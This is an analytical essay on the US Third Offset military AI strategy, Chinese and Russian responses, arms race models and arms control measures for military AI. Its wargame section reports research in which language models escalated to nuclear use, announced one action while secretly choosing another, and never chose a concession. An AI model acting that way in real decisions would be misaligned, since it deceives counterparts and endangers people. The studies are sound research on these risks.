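In 2020 Gentile and colleagues left open whether the Third Offset would offset Chinese and Russian capabilities, but they doubted that any of the technologies then in development would matter as much as those of the Second Offset. Judging by the public evidence available in 2026, the Third Offset has not produced a lasting advantage over either country.

The main problem China posed was its threat to American ships and aircraft near Taiwan. Maven has not yet faced an opponent able to attack its network, the Air Force's uncrewed jets are still on order, and most of the small drones the Pentagon is buying could not cross the Taiwan Strait. Replicator missed its target and, according to Defense One (2026), never had a permanent home or steady funding.

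Russia may even be ahead in its experience of drone warfare. Greg Grant, Work's former aide, has spent much of the past two years with Ukrainian front-line units. He told Manea in November 2025 that Russian forces had three years' practice in drone warfare, which NATO armies lacked. Grant has every reason to present the Third Offset favourably, so his admission is somewhat more credible.

The verdict on the Third Offset could still change. The Pentagon began the study behind the Second Offset in 1973, and 12 years later it had a stealth aircraft in service but not the radar aircraft and missiles it needed to attack Soviet reinforcements. A sceptic could have called the effort a disappointment in 1985, six years before the Gulf War. The Third Offset reached the same age in 2026. Its long-range research programme is also secret and may have produced useful weapons. Even so, a lasting lead looks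 less likely than it did in 1985, because China has the civilian electronics industry that the Soviet Union lacked.

The Third Offset may have helped most in areas that need little AI. According to Grant, it contributed to the Army's interest in sinking ships from land and to the Marine Corps' reorganisation to fight from the islands off China's coast. Missiles on those islands would threaten Chinese ships much as China's missiles threaten American ones. If Grant is right that the Third Offset contributed to these changes, its best answer to A2/AD was largely a new use of Second Offset weapons.

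American companies do have an advantage in AI generally. CEPA, a Washington think tank, finds that the measures are mixed but point to an American lead, and that the US private sector has twice as many AI researchers as China's. But those companies were pursuing profits, and most would have built the same models without the Third Offset. The Pentagon gains from their lead only if it puts the technology to use faster than the PLA does.

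### Three explanations for what rivals did

China and Russia both developed military AI after 2014, but that does not show that the Third Offset caused them to. They might already have been moving toward it, or advances in commercial AI might have prompted every large military to develop it. These three explanations lead to different expectations.

| | Reaction to the Third Offset | Already on this path | Commercial AI drew everyone along |
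|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Interest rises soon after November 2014 | Programmes predate 2014 and continue steadily | Interest rises after civilian breakthroughs, in many countries |
| Stated reasons | The American strategy | Older threats and plans | Civilian AI and economic growth |
| Mix of programmes | Counterparts to American projects | Continuations of older projects | Whatever companies can adapt cheaply |
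| Spending | Military AI spending jumps after 2014 | Steady growth | Civilian investment grows first and military spending follows |

The best evidence from timing that China reacted comes from *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*. The study covers all 140 articles published between 1988 and 2022 in China's largest academic database with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title. One appeared in 1988, and interest remained minimal until 2015, when it began to grow rapidly.

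The growth began soon after Chuck Hagel's speech, but AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol only 16 months after the speech, and annual totals cannot separate the two effects. The search also misses officers who wrote about drones or automated command using other terms. "Intelligentization" became official policy in 2017, so some authors may have added a newly approved word to their titles. Chinese work on the subject also began before 2015, as a state programme had supported AI research since the late 1980s.

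The timing of Russia's military programs suggests that they were not a reaction to the Third Offset. Its jammers and new nuclear missiles were in development before 2014, and its AI-guided drones appeared only after the Third Offset had ended.

The reasons Chinese authors gave lend more support to the idea that China was reacting to the United States. Ninety of the 140 articles mention the United States, and they name it more often than all other countries combined. Wang Li, of a state-owned defence electronics company, wrote in 2017 that the United States had released the Third Offset to widen the gap with its potential opponents and that China "urgently needs to catch up".

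Other authors were thinking of different American achievements. The most cited of the 140 articles is about AlphaGo. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University, who co-wrote it, also drew inspiration from DARPA's Deep Green, which predates the Third Offset. He feared that a country that fell behind in AI might never catch up, because a war might come first. Chinese officers were already worrying about American AI a quarter of a century before Hagel's speech. The 1988 article described American progress in AI for decision-making and urged China to feel "some sense of urgency".

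AlphaGo is hard to classify as either a state or a commercial cause. It came from a company, but Chinese military researchers saw it as evidence of American state power, according to research by Xiao quoted in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026). The PLA may thus have been reacting to the United States but not to anything the Pentagon had done.

The Chinese government also had economic motives. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), China's 2017 AI plan grew out of both a wider search for new sources of growth and the industrial policy Made in China 2025. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* cites analysts who found that the plan closely resembled two White House reports on AI from 2016. But those reports were mainly about civilian research, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the Third Offset was the model.

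The mix of programmes partly supports each explanation. China's uncrewed jets resemble the US Air Force's, and a Reuters investigation carried by Taipei Times (2025) describes Chinese work on software to analyse satellite and drone images quickly, much like Maven. But any military with more images than its analysts can review would want such software. China's efforts to blind American networks continue plans from the 1990s. Russia's guided drones use small civilian computers, which fits the commercial explanation.

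China Brief (2025) reports that Chinese experts also drew lessons from the war in Ukraine about what autonomous systems could do and how an enemy might stop them. Any Chinese drone programme that began after 2022 may therefore have been influenced more by that war than by the Third Offset.

Spending should be the most direct test, but CSET's estimate of Chinese military AI spending is for 2020, and there is no comparable figure for 2013. Civilian investment was already large by 2017, when China accounted for 48 percent of the world's equity investment in AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment. This fits the commercial explanation, though it does not rule out a jump in secret military budgets a year or two earlier.

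The evidence suggests that the Third Offset sped up China's work on military AI and supplied some of its vocabulary, but did not start it. The PLA would probably still have held its 2016 workshop on AlphaGo without Hagel's speech. Had the civilian advances behind AlphaGo not happened, the speech would have led to worried articles, but the PLA would have had much less to buy. The Third Offset seems to have had little effect of its own in Russia.

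### Richardson's equation

The question of how far one country's arms cause another's is older than AI. Lewis Fry Richardson, a physicist and Quaker, began describing the causes of war in equations while he was serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives the equation for the first of two rivals as:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

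Let *x* be China's level of military AI and *y* the American level. The left side, dx/dt, is how fast China's level is changing. The number *k* measures how strongly China reacts to the American level. The number *a* measures how much China's existing level slows further growth, since weapons cost money to keep and people tire of paying. Richardson called *g* "grievance", but it can stand for anything that pushes China to arm regardless of the American level, including domestic ambition and better technology.

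The American level follows a matching equation, dy/dt = lx − by + h, where *l* is the American reaction to China, *b* is the drag and *h* is the American counterpart of *g*. The two levels settle if *ab* is greater than *kl*, because the drag outweighs the reactions. If *kl* is greater, each side's increase provokes a larger one and both levels grow without limit.

The claim that the Third Offset made China follow amounts to saying that *k* was large. The other explanations both put most of the weight on *g*. An invented example shows why totals alone cannot settle the matter. Suppose both countries start at 100, both grow by 10 percent a year, and *a* is 0.2:

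- If *k* is 0.3 and *g* is zero, China adds 30 in reaction to the United States and loses 20 to drag. It ends the year at 110.
- If *k* is zero and *g* is 30, China adds 30 for its own reasons and loses 20 to drag. It also ends the year at 110.

In the second year, China's reaction to the United States would rise to 33. Richardson's *g* is constant, but if commercial AI kept improving, *g* could rise to 33 as well, and China would reach 121 either way. Someone who saw only the totals could not tell whether China was reacting to the United States or would have done the same anyway.

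Smith calls this an identification problem. He adds that such figures can also appear when two countries are both responding to a third, as China and the United States may now be doing with the war in Ukraine.

To estimate *k*, a researcher would need a change in the American effort that had nothing to do with China or with progress in AI. The Third Offset ended in 2018, but the Pentagon kept many of the same aims under James Mattis's new strategy, so there was no clear American slowdown for China to react to. The fact that China did not slow down afterwards therefore doesn't show that *k* was small.

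The researcher would also need many years of reliable figures for both countries. Bloomberg Government put American military spending on AI research at $5 billion in 2020. CSET estimated that China spent more than $1.6 billion that year and thought the United States spent roughly the same. The two American figures evidently cover different things, and with so large a gap for a single year, nobody can calculate *k* from public data.

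Better data might not help much. *Arms Race Modeling* tested 12 pairs of countries commonly described as arms race rivals and found that in most pairs, each country's spending was independent of the other's. According to Smith, India and Pakistan showed a more stable pattern of action and reaction from 1962 to 1997, but it seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Richardson said his equations merely described "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

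As in the second equation, the Pentagon was reacting too. According to Grant, China and Russia built up their guided weapons after studying the 1991 Gulf War, and the Third Offset was a reply to those weapons. The United States provoked China if the story begins with the Gulf War or in November 2014, but China provoked the United States if it begins with China's missile build-up in the 1990s.

Washington may also have had domestic motives. Gentile and colleagues acknowledge an argument that officials labelled China and Russia competitors to justify spending on new technology, but do not judge whether it is true. If it is, part of what looks like an American reaction should be counted in *h*.

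### Whether this is an arms race

American officials have often called the competition a race. A Lawfare article that disputes this idea quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that military AI "is going to be a race" in which "speed wins". *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* also describes an arms race and warns that fear on both sides could make it a self-fulfilling prophecy.

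Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, rejects the term "arms race" for AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He argues that AI is a general-purpose technology with mostly civilian uses, more like electricity than a missile or a tank. He also applies the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which at least two rivals increase their military spending unusually fast because of their rivalry and not because of domestic forces. Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation normal, and set the threshold for an arms race at above 10 percent. By Bloomberg Government's estimate, AI made up about 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget in 2020, far too little to drive such growth.

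Many researchers share part of this view. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, though they accept that it could include one in military uses. Kania, writing for the Hoover Institution, thought the term "arms race" was inadequate but warned that AI could worsen the security dilemma, because rivals cannot easily see how good each other's software is and may overestimate it.

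The spending figures have changed a great deal since 2021. The Pentagon requested about $75 billion for drones and defences against them for 2027, and its total request was 42 percent larger than the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The drone request is 5 percent of the $1.5 trillion total. ExecutiveGov reports that it would triple spending on such systems.

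These are requests, and $350 billion of the total depended on a separate budget bill, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The huge increase for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group is also partly bookkeeping. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request combined work on uncrewed systems from across the department.

Even if Congress approved everything, the competition would not clearly meet Wallace's definition. China's announced defence budget, which leaves out some military spending, has recently grown by about 7 percent a year, faster than his normal range but below his threshold. Not every drone is an AI weapon, and many of those the Pentagon is buying still need a pilot. Scharre told Rodriguez in a later interview that AI was still only about 1 percent of the defence budget, and called the contest an "adoption competition".

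"Arms race" is therefore a poor name for AI competition as a whole, but it may become a fair one for drones and the weapons that shoot them down. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that smaller wars speed up this part of the competition, because armies test new weapons in them and other countries then want those weapons. It says smaller wars have a real effect on arms racing between the great powers, but that the direction and size of the effect are disputed.

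The name matters because officials who believe they are in a race may cut testing short. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with rotors that tilt so it can take off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service members. This happened when no other country was close to fielding such an aircraft, so the pressure of a real race could be worse.

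Scharre also sees a danger in competing over the speed of decisions. Robert Work asked what the United States should do if its rivals let machines make decisions faster than people could, even if the decisions were bad. Each side might then hand over more decisions to keep up, and both could lose control of a war without either gaining an advantage. Such a contest could be dangerous even if spending were far below Wallace's threshold.

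### Whether restraint would have ceded the lead

Hegseth has argued against restraint, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The evidence on China partly supports him. If China had its own reasons to develop military AI, it would probably have built much the same weapons even if the Pentagon had held back. The United States would then have faced those weapons without its early experience of Maven. The Pentagon also could not have stopped Google DeepMind from building AlphaGo, which alarmed the PLA at least as much as Hagel's speech did.

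Restraint would have given up a lead only if the Third Offset had produced one. By 2018 it had produced one AI tool in use on a few missions and some promising demonstrations, but no large force of autonomous weapons. Chinese authors were reacting mostly to American speeches, plans and research projects, because there were few weapons to react to.

The Pentagon might therefore have done the same research with less publicity. It could have developed Maven without presenting AI as the way to regain superiority over China, and Chinese officers would have had less reason to demand a programme of their own. But a quieter Third Offset might have achieved less in Washington, because Work used the label and the speeches to move a reluctant bureaucracy. He also wanted China to know enough about American plans to be deterred.

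Patell and Guest consider a more demanding kind of restraint, in which the United States would show that it would not use very powerful future AI to threaten another country's survival. They see this as a way to protect Americans from a rival that might otherwise attack before the United States gained such AI. They point out that the United States sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability, even though this reduced its ability to win a nuclear war.

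Such a promise is hard to make believable. A government that gained overwhelming power might no longer care about the consequences of breaking its word, and a new president might not share the old one's intentions, as the American reversal at the United Nations over autonomous weapons shows. Patell and Guest still think partial reassurance can help, because a rival unsure of American power or intentions may need only a little more confidence to decide against war.

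The strongest case for restraint with the Third Offset's weapons is for fielding them more slowly. A four-year halt in research may be hard to make up. A few more months of testing would be a much smaller setback, and could show whether a system works before anyone has to rely on it. The hardest part of Replicator was getting different drones to work together, and the Pentagon could not have solved that by delivering them sooner.

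## Which stabilising measures the record supports

Military AI could help start a war between nuclear powers even if neither wants one. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) examines how this might happen and why it might not. If software speeds up conventional fighting, leaders may fear losing a war before they have had time to think. They could respond by preparing to launch nuclear weapons on warning of an attack, or by authorising local commanders to launch them.

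Warning systems are a related worry because there is too little data on real nuclear attacks to train the software, so engineers would have to use simulated ones. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and reported a malfunction. An officer who trusted the machine more might have reported an attack. But good software could also recognise a real launch sooner, which would give leaders more time to check.

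Uncrewed craft could also cause accidents. *Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024) describes how a Russian fighter dumped fuel and flew in front of an American drone over the Black Sea in March 2023, then struck and destroyed it. Nobody died, which probably made the incident easier to contain. But pilots may take more risks around uncrewed craft because no one is aboard, and an uncrewed craft that misjudged a close approach could fire on a ship with a crew.

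Finally, AI could make nuclear forces easier to find. Drones might follow mobile missile launchers, and sensors in narrow seas might detect passing submarines. A country that feared losing its missiles might then use them first. Horowitz doubts that forces will become this vulnerable soon. An attacker would have to track every launcher at once and hit them all before they moved, and small underwater drones have limited power and trouble communicating. He expects countries that trust their ability to retaliate to take fewer risks with AI in their nuclear systems. If he is right, threatening a rival's retaliatory forces may push the rival to automate its nuclear systems in dangerous ways.

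### Wargames with people and language models

Much of the evidence comes from wargames, because no two nuclear powers have yet faced each other in a crisis with AI on both sides. In a wargame RAND described in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 214 national security experts, divided into 48 teams, responded to a simulated crisis near Taiwan. Each team first set rules for using a new AI weapon against Chinese militia boats. The researchers varied what they told the teams about the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training. They then told every team that the president had used the weapon and that a misfire had caused Chinese casualties. Neither accuracy nor training had a measurable effect on the teams' choices, although 48 teams may be too few to detect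 a small effect. China's reaction to the misfire did affect what the teams did next.

Language models played the same game and made many of the same choices as the experts, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely to let the weapon handle targeting. The models' choices changed little whether the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an action and secretly chose one, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation sometimes replaced a choice with a more violent one, and only the side that had made the choice knew this was an accident.

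Deadlines seemed to strongly affect how the models played. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline but won six of the eight with one. It used at least tactical nuclear weapons in all eight of those games. It reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident had made an already extreme choice worse. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when losing. But only some scenarios had deadlines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios' other features. A game with a winner may also encourage risks that a real leader would avoid.

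In the newest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues used separate questions instead of a continuing game. They wrote 151 scenarios, adapted them for different countries and put each version to eight models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model, and almost all of these were threats.

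The models were also inconsistent. They gave the same answer all five times to only 43 percent of the crisis questions. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not know this. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers for comparison, so they cannot say whether officials would be more consistent. Newer models are already on sale and may behave differently, but the inconsistency is a good reason to ask a model the same question many times before relying on its advice.

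### Counting drones and counting silos

Suppose two countries agree that each may have 10,000 attack drones, provided that a person approves every attack.

1. Inspectors visit the bases and count 10,000 drones.
2. They watch a test in which the drones find targets and wait for approval.
3. The inspectors go home.
4. The owner sends the drones a software update that changes one setting, and they no longer wait.

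After the update, the drones look the same and there are still 10,000 of them. The owner could also reverse the update before the next inspection. Even a government that had left the software alone could not prove that it had.

The Soviet Union would have had to dig new missile silos to exceed the 1972 limit on them, which took months and was visible to satellites. Even the later limits on missiles with several warheads relied on flight tests that the other side could observe. By contrast, a country can test a drone's software in a simulator indoors, where other countries can't observe it.

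*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives another Cold War example. Inspectors under the INF Treaty measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No equivalent measurement shows what an AI system will do in battle, and methods for examining the inside of a neural network are not yet reliable enough to settle a dispute between governments.

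Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to define dangerous capabilities and build tools to detect them. One possibility is equipment that monitors software continuously and reports any change. Another is to build the requirement for human approval into the hardware, where a software update cannot remove it. Such tools would allow some agreements that are impossible now, but they would not guarantee them. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to ban MIRVs even though American experts thought they could monitor a ban.

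### When arms control has worked

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) examines attempts to limit weapons since ancient times and finds that governments are more willing to give up a weapon if it seems horrible and has little military value. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than poison gas, but governments have kept them because they are so effective. In 1139 the Pope banned the use of crossbows against Christians, but European armies adopted them anyway.

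An arms control agreement needs willing parties, a clear line between what is allowed and what is forbidden, a practical way to obey the rule in war, and some means of seeing whether others obey it. Agreement is easier when only a few countries have the weapon. Complete bans have generally lasted better than rules about how to use a weapon. For example, governments agreed not to use lasers designed to blind people permanently, and armies could accept this because they may still use lasers that dazzle temporarily. Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to matter little. Governments keep to limits mainly because they fear that their rivals will otherwise respond in kind.

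Military AI as a whole does badly by these standards. It is useful, many countries can build it, and "no AI" is a much vaguer rule than "no gas". A workable agreement would have to cover something narrower, and the table compares five possibilities.

| Measure | What it would limit | How a rival could check | Why both sides might accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use | Letting software decide on a nuclear launch | Hardly at all from outside | Leaders want to keep the decision |
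| Incidents agreement | How uncrewed craft behave near other forces | By watching them in each encounter | Neither side gives up a weapon |
| Exchanges on testing | Nothing directly | By comparing methods and attending demonstrations | Both fear accidents |
| Limits on weapons or targets | Certain machines, or attacks on certain things | By size, range and load, or by conduct | Low military value or shared fear |
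| Limits on computing power | The largest military AI models | By tracking chips and data centres | Only if the limit favours neither side |

### Human control of nuclear use

By Jensen and colleagues' count, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Israel and North Korea are the exceptions. Rivals have to take these promises largely on trust, but that matters less than it would for promises about drones, because leaders have their own reasons to keep nuclear decisions for themselves.

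The promise is weakest where a government fears that a surprise attack would kill its leaders. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that situation, though accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. In most accounts, it would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond. Horowitz thinks that North Korea, or even Pakistan, might be more tempted by automation than countries with more secure nuclear forces.

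One proposal, published in War on the Rocks, is for a joint declaration by the nuclear powers, on the grounds that it would not require them to give up any capability. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) recommends that countries also limit themselves, because an international agreement would be hard to verify. Both ideas are sensible, but a commitment would be more useful if, unlike the Lima statement, it also covered warnings of an attack. It could require, for example, that a trained person check each warning against a second, independent source before it reaches the president or party leader.

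### An incidents agreement for uncrewed craft

In May 1972, the day before they signed the ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement to prevent dangerous encounters on and over the high seas. Their warships had been following each other closely and sometimes colliding. The agreement required captains to keep well clear of each other, to signal what they were doing, and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships. Naval officers from both countries met every year to discuss what had gone wrong. The agreement did not limit the number of ships or weapons.

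Shugart says the Russian fighter's behaviour over the Black Sea would have violated this agreement if the American drone had been crewed. Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on it, that would also let governments share information about the machines they deploy. Scharre and Lamberth suggest rules for how autonomous ships behave near other vessels and how armed machines signal before using force.

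An incidents agreement is the most practical of the five measures because its rules largely avoid the verification problem. An American captain can see that a Chinese drone has come too close without reading its software. If an update changed the drone's behaviour overnight, the captain would notice at the next encounter.

It would not stop deliberate intimidation. The 1972 agreement was still in force when Russian jets flew low past the USS *Donald Cook* in 2016. If a drone always gives way, a rival might also repeatedly drive it off course, so the rules would need exceptions.

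According to Breaking Defense, experts in a tabletop game run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refuses to join, or signs and then ignores them. The experts reasoned that doing so would still reduce the risk of accidents.

### Testing, weapons and computing power

Governments could exchange information about how they test military AI by comparing methods, describing past failures or inviting observers to a demonstration. Hatz cites research on American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, which found that complex technologies required more trust because explaining them could reveal secrets. Rivals would therefore do better to begin with general test methods than with the results for a particular weapon.

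The benefits may be modest. The experts in Lamparth and colleagues' game set much the same rules for an accurate weapon as for an inaccurate one, so better information may not change decisions. Hatz describes a model of technology races in which spending on safety can increase the danger by encouraging countries to deploy immature systems sooner.

Limits on particular weapons are easier to check if they apply to something visible. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that governments worried about swarms of small drones could ban all small armed drones, however simple their software. The INF Treaty similarly banned conventional missiles along with nuclear ones. But neither Ukraine nor the United States would now give up its small drones.

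Nuclear-armed uncrewed aircraft and submarines are a better candidate for a ban, since most countries do not have them. The United States planned its B-21 bomber with a crew partly to avoid putting nuclear weapons on an uncrewed aircraft. Russia would be the obstacle, because the ban would cover its Poseidon torpedo.

Limits on targets have a poor record in war. In the early 20th century, governments tried to restrict the bombing of cities and attacks by submarines, and both efforts failed. A peacetime rule might do better, such as an agreement between countries to keep their underwater drones away from one another's missile submarines. Violations by quiet drones would be hard to detect, but even partial compliance could make countries feel that their nuclear forces are safer.

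Computing power is easier to limit than software in one respect, because chips are physical and few companies can make the most advanced ones. Fujimoto and Benz propose studying limits that would apply only to the computing power behind military AI, with shared equipment to monitor its use. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that more computing power makes military AI more dangerous. Russia's Molniya drone, which uses a cheap civilian computer, suggests that the link can be weak. Governments would also struggle to distinguish large military models from civilian ones trained in similar data centres.

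Governments would also disagree about where to set the limit. In 1946 the United States offered the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. According to research that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China might see a limit on computing power the same way if it were set while American companies had far better chips.

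### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Most of these ideas borrow from nuclear arms control, and the comparison has limits. Fujimoto and Benz list several differences. Private companies lead in AI, whereas governments developed nuclear weapons. Programmers can copy software without the large plants and special materials that nuclear weapons require. AI also changes so quickly that a system might be obsolete before negotiators finish a treaty on it.

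Biological weapons may be a closer parallel to AI than nuclear weapons are. Much biological research has both civilian and military uses, and many companies and governments carry it out. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation. Hatz nevertheless defends the nuclear comparison, because it is useful to discover that a successful nuclear policy, such as counting weapons, would not work for AI.

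### Agreeing before deployment

Limits are easier to accept before a weapon enters service, because no army depends on it yet and no government office has a budget to protect. But Scharre and Lamberth point out that governments may refuse to give up something whose value they don't yet know. The country in the lead has the least reason to agree, as the United States showed with MIRVs, and once its rival catches up, both have weapons they do not want to lose.

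Many kinds of military AI are past the early stage. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists systems already in use in the air, on land and at sea. Others are less advanced, including large swarms of different types of drones and AI in nuclear command. Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* summarises a case for negotiating an incidents agreement now, while the technology is mature enough to matter but governments can still influence what they build.

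Uncertainty about who is ahead might help arms control, because if neither government knows which of them a rule will favour, both have more reason to consider a fair one. The United States has used its battle networks in war and has the leading AI companies, while China can make more drones. Péczeli (2024) argues that arms control can manage competition in emerging technologies but should not try to limit their development. That seems right for most military AI, though a ban might still work for a few weapons that nobody needs.

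### Whether secrecy is safer

Opponents of limits argue that a country is safer if its rivals know as little as possible. Inspectors might find weaknesses that an enemy could exploit in war. A rival that is unsure what American weapons can do may also hesitate to attack, which was part of Robert Work's reason for concealing some of them. Fujimoto and Benz cite another argument, that arms control can make war more likely by weakening the restraint created by a balance of power.

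The objection to inspections is serious, because the code that shows whether a drone waits for approval might also show how to deceive it. But the objection does not apply to an incidents agreement or a promise about nuclear use, since neither requires access to software. Secrecy is also hard to maintain. Hatz cites the Soviet spies who obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, despite its strict security.

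Deterrence also requires some things to be clear. Uncertainty about how many drones the United States has might make a Chinese admiral cautious, but if he can't tell whether a drone approaching his ship is attacking or malfunctioning, he has a reason to shoot it down. RAND expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals in a crisis, especially attempts to calm it. The Pentagon could keep the number, range and software of its drones secret and still publish the distance at which they will turn away from another country's ships.
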